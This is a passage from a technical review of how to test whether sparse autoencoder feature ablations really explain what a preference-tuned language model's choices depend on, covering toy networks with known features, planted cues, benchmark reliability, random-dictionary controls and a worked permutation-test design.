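| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |

"Other simple structure" mostly means that the changes stayed within a few shared directions. The analysis found no clear pattern for most of the remaining features, though one may exist.

A feature can have large effects even when they are inconsistent across prompts. Removing nine pointer-like features from the TopK SAE together lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing similarly active random features left it at 93.6% on average. Inconsistent effects make sense for a feature that helps with copying, because it has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Even if such a feature has a strong effect, a label that names a single output would be wrong.

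For preference-tuned models, comparing the whole vocabulary may be too strict, because a style feature could favour the chosen response in every pair through different words each time, and so have a consistent effect on the preference loss. An average effect can also be misleading. If ablating a feature lowers the preference gap by 0.3 in half the pairs and raises it by 0.1 in the other half, the average drop is 0.1, but the feature helps in only half of them. Reporting the spread of effects as well as the average would show this.

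### Can an experiment refute the explanation?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that many explanations of this kind fall short of being falsifiable, that is, of being stated so that a test could show them to be wrong. Editing a feature often affects several behaviours, so its role is unclear. The same edit may have different effects on similar inputs. Several features may also influence one behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is the real cause. The paper cites a refusal feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text but that failed to generalise to web text.

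Lee and colleagues' main example is a neuron in a translation model that leads it to use the masculine form for a doctor. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well. Only the "doctor" label implies that the model infers gender from profession, but ablating the neuron on this data gives the same result under either label. They acknowledge that causal methods do better than visualisations in this respect, and describe the methods' hypotheses as weakly to moderately falsifiable.

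The best reply is that the objection applies mainly to the label given to the feature. "Ablating this feature raises the preference loss by 1 on these 500 pairs" is a precise claim that repeating the experiment could refute. "The model depends on politeness" becomes testable once a researcher states what it predicts for inputs that separate politeness from the properties that usually accompany it. In the translation example, sentences about female doctors and male nurses would be the equivalent inputs. Such predictions do fail, as the "Are you sure?" test of the sycophancy heads showed.

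Even when a label passes such tests, other labels also fit all the inputs tried so far. New contrasts can rule out some of them, but never all. For politeness, the most useful contrasts are pairs of answers that rarely occur in preference data, such as a curt answer with headings and a polite answer in a single plain sentence.

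## How can the method itself be tested?

Researchers can test an intervention method by applying it to a network when they already know which features it depends on. If ablation picks out the wrong features there, they have little reason to trust its results on a preference-tuned model.

### A toy network with known features

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained a small network to compress 32 input features into 8 dimensions and reconstruct them. The network dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22 along directions that Bal could read from the weights. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on the 8-dimensional activations and matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the most similar direction, ignoring the sign. A match counted as a recovery if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

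A close match shows that two directions agree, but the SAE feature may still have the wrong effect. To find out, Bal presented one true feature at a time, ablated the matched SAE feature and computed

specificity = drop in the true feature's output / average absolute change in the other outputs

If the target falls by 0.5 and the others change by 0.004 on average, the specificity is 125. A value near 1 means the ablation changed the target and the others about equally. For steering, Bal left the true feature out, switched the SAE feature on and measured the rise in the same way.

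Averaging over the other outputs can hide a concentrated side effect. Suppose an ablation lowers the target output by 0.5, moves one other output by 0.31 and leaves the remaining 30 unchanged. The average change in the other outputs is 0.01, which gives a specificity of 50, even though one of them moved more than half as far as the target.

In the first run, an SAE with 4 active features per input had a median ablation specificity of 169. For an SAE with 13, the median was zero, because 17 of the 22 matched SAE features were never active when their true feature was present. Bal calls such matches causally inert because ablating them changes nothing, although their directions may still affect the output.

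The paper's abstract reports that up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 mark were inert. That figure is 17 out of 22, but the 22 include every match, whether or not it passed the mark. SAEs of this kind recovered only about 11% of the true features, or two or three of the 22, and the paper names only one of the 17 as passing the mark.

Bal later retrained both SAEs with stricter control over the order of calculations, so that repeated runs give identical results:

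| | 4 active features | 13 active features |
|---|---|---|
| True features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Inert among the recovered | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |
| Median steering specificity | 38 | 17 |

The second SAE went from recovering about 11% of the true features to 82%. Bal attributes the new counts to the changed training procedure, but the first experiment's three training runs differed by only a few percentage points, so there may be another cause.

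All five inert matches in the table involve true features that the toy network stored in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, have a cosine similarity of −0.9998, and both were closest to the same SAE feature. That SAE feature was active whenever feature 1 was present. It was never active when feature 8 was present, because SAE activations can't be negative. But forcing it to a negative value raised the output for feature 8 with a specificity of 310. Bal concludes that a feature can be useless for monitoring a concept and still be good for steering it.

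Some of the five cases may be matching errors rather than failures of the SAE. The SAE can reconstruct feature 8 only with other features that point at least partly in its direction, and a matching rule that took sign into account would have chosen from those features. Bal doesn't report which match that rule would have produced.

Signs also caused an error in Bal's own code. The first version of the steering test always pushed the matched feature upwards. In a test case where the match pointed the other way, this pushed the output below zero, the ReLU set it to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0. The corrected code stores the sign separately and requires it for every steering test. Bal noticed the error because the right answer was known. In a language model, the same zero could have been mistaken for a real result.

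Bal also tried the method on GPT-2 small, defining each of 83 concepts by eight prompts with the concept and eight without. Even with the required similarity lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a match, and one of those was inert. The median ablation specificity was 1.6, so the values above 100 from the toy network do not predict the values for a real model.

### Dependences planted in language models

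Training a real language model on preference data with a planted cue gives a known answer to test the method against. Moya and colleagues built two such datasets and trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on them with DPO. In one, the model recommends one of two hotels. Which hotel is better depends on price, distance, star rating and some fixed noise, while seven other fields, such as the age of the building, only correlate with quality. In the other, the safer of two responses always wins, and it usually contains more copies of a certain emoji. Separate test sets reverse these correlations, so a model that relies on the cue does badly on them.

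Training on additional ties (pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the cue) reduces the model's reliance on the cue. Accuracy on the reversed hotel pairs was 74.6% with 500 randomly chosen ties and 92.1% with the 500 ties on which the model had shown the strongest preference. For the emojis, the corresponding figures were 59.3% and 68.4%.

Moya and colleagues' models would make a good test of SAE feature ablation, which their study did not include. Ablating emoji features should raise accuracy on the reversed pairs and lower it on pairs with the original correlation. Both effects should shrink in models trained with more ties. A model trained on the same responses with emojis inserted at random would help measure false alarms, since that training should not cause it to start relying on emojis.

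A method that works on one model with a planted quirk may fail on another. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to show harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training recipes, three of them based on DPO, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One of their detection methods was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It revealed the quirk in 41.1% of cases on average, but in only 10.8% when they had added the quirk to a full DPO dataset from ordinary post-training. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the paper omits them from its main results.

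These experiments measure whether an investigator can discover an unknown quirk, which is harder than testing a named group of features. But a cue planted with a small, concentrated dataset is probably easier to find than one learned from a large, varied set of preferences. A fair test of ablation should include both kinds of cue.

### What the benchmark suites measure

SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs, includes three tests with interventions:

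| Test | Intervention | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal | Ablate the features most associated with a misleading property | A probe's reliance on that property |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Ablate the features that matter most to one probe | That probe's accuracy, but not that of related probes |
| RAVEL | Replace features of one entity with those of another | One fact in the model's completions, but not other facts |

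Spurious correlation removal resembles the question about preference data. It trains a probe on examples with a misleading pattern, such as all the doctors being male, then ablates the features associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. But it measures the effect on the probe, not on the language model. RAVEL tests the language model's own output. For example, one edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

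*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked the first two tests on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Chanin gave one SAE the true directions and true activations of the 4,096 most common features. On spurious correlation removal, this ideal SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the test ablated 500 features instead of the usual 10, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Scores on targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with true quality at the test's usual setting, and with 50 or more ablated features they fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin advises against using either test.

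RAVEL's overall score varied by only about 0.2% between runs on the same SAE. Its measure of whether an edit has the intended effect was noisier, and two single runs would have to differ by about 0.075 for the difference to be reliable. Chanin couldn't check RAVEL against known features because RAVEL needs a real language model. A later suite, *CE-Bench* by Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), measures how interpretable a dictionary is by comparing features on contrasting pairs of stories, so it can't replace the intervention tests.

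### Random networks and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model labelled the features, and the labels predicted activations about as well as labels for the trained models did, especially in the larger models. But the features from the random networks were simpler. Most were active on one or a few particular tokens, while features in the trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

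A random network's features still carry information about which words are in the text, so a label such as "the word 'please'" can describe one accurately. A high label score is therefore weak evidence that a feature takes part in anything the model learned. The experiment doesn't directly test ablation, because a random network predicts text so badly that it has no behaviour for ablation to disrupt.

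Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted the SAE's dictionary of feature directions. In one control, they fixed all the directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, they let each direction move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed above 0.8. On RAVEL, SAEs of the second kind scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72. They conclude that such scores can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

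The restricted directions are less random than this suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept that was at right angles to the starting direction. That is about 30 times the typical similarity of two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, the main model in these experiments. With completely fixed directions, the RAVEL score was 0.57–0.62, clearly below that of trained SAEs. This is still high for a dictionary of random directions, presumably because RAVEL trains a selection of features for each edit and can combine many of the 73,728 random directions.

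A fixed random dictionary would be a useful control for preference studies. Researchers can select features from it by the same rule they use for the SAE's dictionary, such as how much the features' activations differ between chosen and rejected responses. If ablating the random features has the same effect as ablating the SAE's features, the effect came mostly from the selection rule, and the SAE's learned directions added little.

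### Other seeds and simpler directions

SAEs trained from different random seeds can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds when they trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. They recommend treating an SAE as a practical way to break up activations, rather than as a list of the features the model truly uses.

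The features that change with the seed seem to matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close counterpart in about 75% of the other SAEs. The researchers then compared the effect of removing stable features, which almost always reappeared, with that of removing unstable ones, which almost never did. The unstable features were active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable feature, but the loss still rose much less.

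The unstable features also lay in roughly the same subspace in every SAE, so the SAEs had mostly divided the same subspace in different ways. A feature that fails to reappear in a second SAE may therefore still reflect something real. A second SAE is a fairer test of a group of features than of a single feature, because groups from the two SAEs can cover the same subspace even if their individual features differ.

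The method can also be compared with simpler ones. Chanin cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which logistic regression on the activations beat probes built from SAE features, and the AxBench paper, in which steering with SAE features did worse than prompting or adding the difference between two average activations. These results concern detection and control rather than dependence, but they make the average difference in activations between chosen and rejected responses a sensible baseline for ablation. If removing that one direction weakens the preference as much as removing 40 SAE features, with no more damage elsewhere, then the SAE has provided labels but not a better explanation of what the preference depends on.

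### A worked design

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a tuned model's preferences depend on formatting features. The researcher first divides the preference pairs by prompt into a selection set and a test set. Using the selection set, the researcher picks 40 features and writes down the group, the replacement value, the layer and the metric. None of these may change once the test begins.

On the test set, ablating the formatting group shrinks the average gap in log-probability per token from 0.20 to 0.12, an effect of 0.08. (All these numbers are invented.) To judge whether that is unusual, the researcher draws 999 random groups of 40 features from the same dictionary and ablates each in the same way. The random groups need to match the formatting group in how often their features are active and in how far the edits move the activation. Frequency matters because rarely active features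 have fewer chances to affect anything, as Gerasimov and colleagues' four-to-one rule shows.

The researcher should match the length of the combined edit as well as the size of each feature's edit, if necessary by rescaling the random edits. If ten features are active at a token and each edit has length 1, the combined edit moves the activation by √10 ≈ 3.2 when the edits are at right angles, but by √(10 + 90 × 0.2) ≈ 5.3 when every two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.2. Features for lists, headings and bold text probably have similar directions, so their combined edit is likely to be longer than that of unrelated features.

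The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of random groups with an effect at least as large) / (999 + 1)

If no random group reaches 0.08, p = 1/1,000 = 0.001. The added 1 counts the formatting group itself. If it were just another random group, all 1,000 groups would be equally likely to have the largest effect, so its chance of ranking first would be 1 in 1,000. If 24 random groups did at least as well, p would be 0.025. With only ten random controls, the number Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the smallest possible p is 1/11, or about 0.09. The FSRL study of style in Gemma had no matched random groups.

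The researcher also reports that the ablation removed 40% of the gap, because a small p-value doesn't mean a large effect. The researcher then repeats the test on pairs from a different source, without selecting the features again, because all 1,000 groups were tested on the same pairs and the p-value can't show whether the result holds for other prompts.

Next, the researcher removes a quarter, half and three quarters of each activation to check that the effect grows steadily as more is removed. The researcher then uses the same selection rule to pick a new group of features from an SAE trained with another seed. This group should have a similar effect.

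The last check is for general damage to the model. The researcher reports the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately, measures the loss on ordinary text, and compares both with the results for the random groups. If the formatting group raises the loss on ordinary text far more than the random groups do, the smaller gap may just reflect general damage.

### Screening a whole dictionary

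The design tests one group of features, fixed in advance. Testing each of 16,384 features separately at a 5% threshold would instead let about 819 (0.05 × 16,384) pass by chance, even if none of them mattered. If 200 features did matter and the screen found them all, about 809 of the others would also pass, so about 80% of the features that passed would be false alarms.

A stricter threshold lets fewer features pass by chance but requires more random comparisons. At 0.001, the lowest threshold that 999 random comparisons allow, about 16 features would still pass by chance. The standard Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5% by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.000003. Reaching that threshold would take at least 327,679 random comparisons per feature.

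Repeating the screen on new pairs takes less work. If chance alone produced the 819 false alarms, about 41 would pass again at the 5% level. The researcher can also use the first screen only to choose a group, then test that group once on new data, as in the worked design. That single test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. New data won't remove a feature that passed because its direction overlaps with an important one, since the overlap is the same on every dataset.

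### Which errors the checks rule out

| Check | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Selecting the group on separate data | Choosing features for their chance effects on the test pairs |
| Matched random groups | Crediting the group with an effect that any edit of that size would have |
| Several doses | Relying on activations far outside the normal range |
| Prompts from another source | Generalising from a peculiarity of one dataset |
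| A second dictionary | Mistaking one SAE's way of dividing the activations for a fact about the model |
| Separate log-probabilities and ordinary text | Mistaking general damage for a lost preference |

These checks mainly guard against false positives. If intervening on the formatting group has no effect, redundant features may be compensating for the change, and detecting this requires joint ablation.

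A group of features can also pass every check with the wrong label. For example, features labelled "headings" may actually track how well an answer is organised. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested labels more directly by inserting a few tokens associated with the features into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the candidate "reasoning" features became active, so many of them may detect typical words rather than reasoning.

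The equivalent test here would add headings to a disorganised answer and remove them from a well-organised one, though other labels might still fit the results. Even with the planted emojis, where Moya and colleagues know which cue they added, the features that respond to it could also respond to something else in the text.
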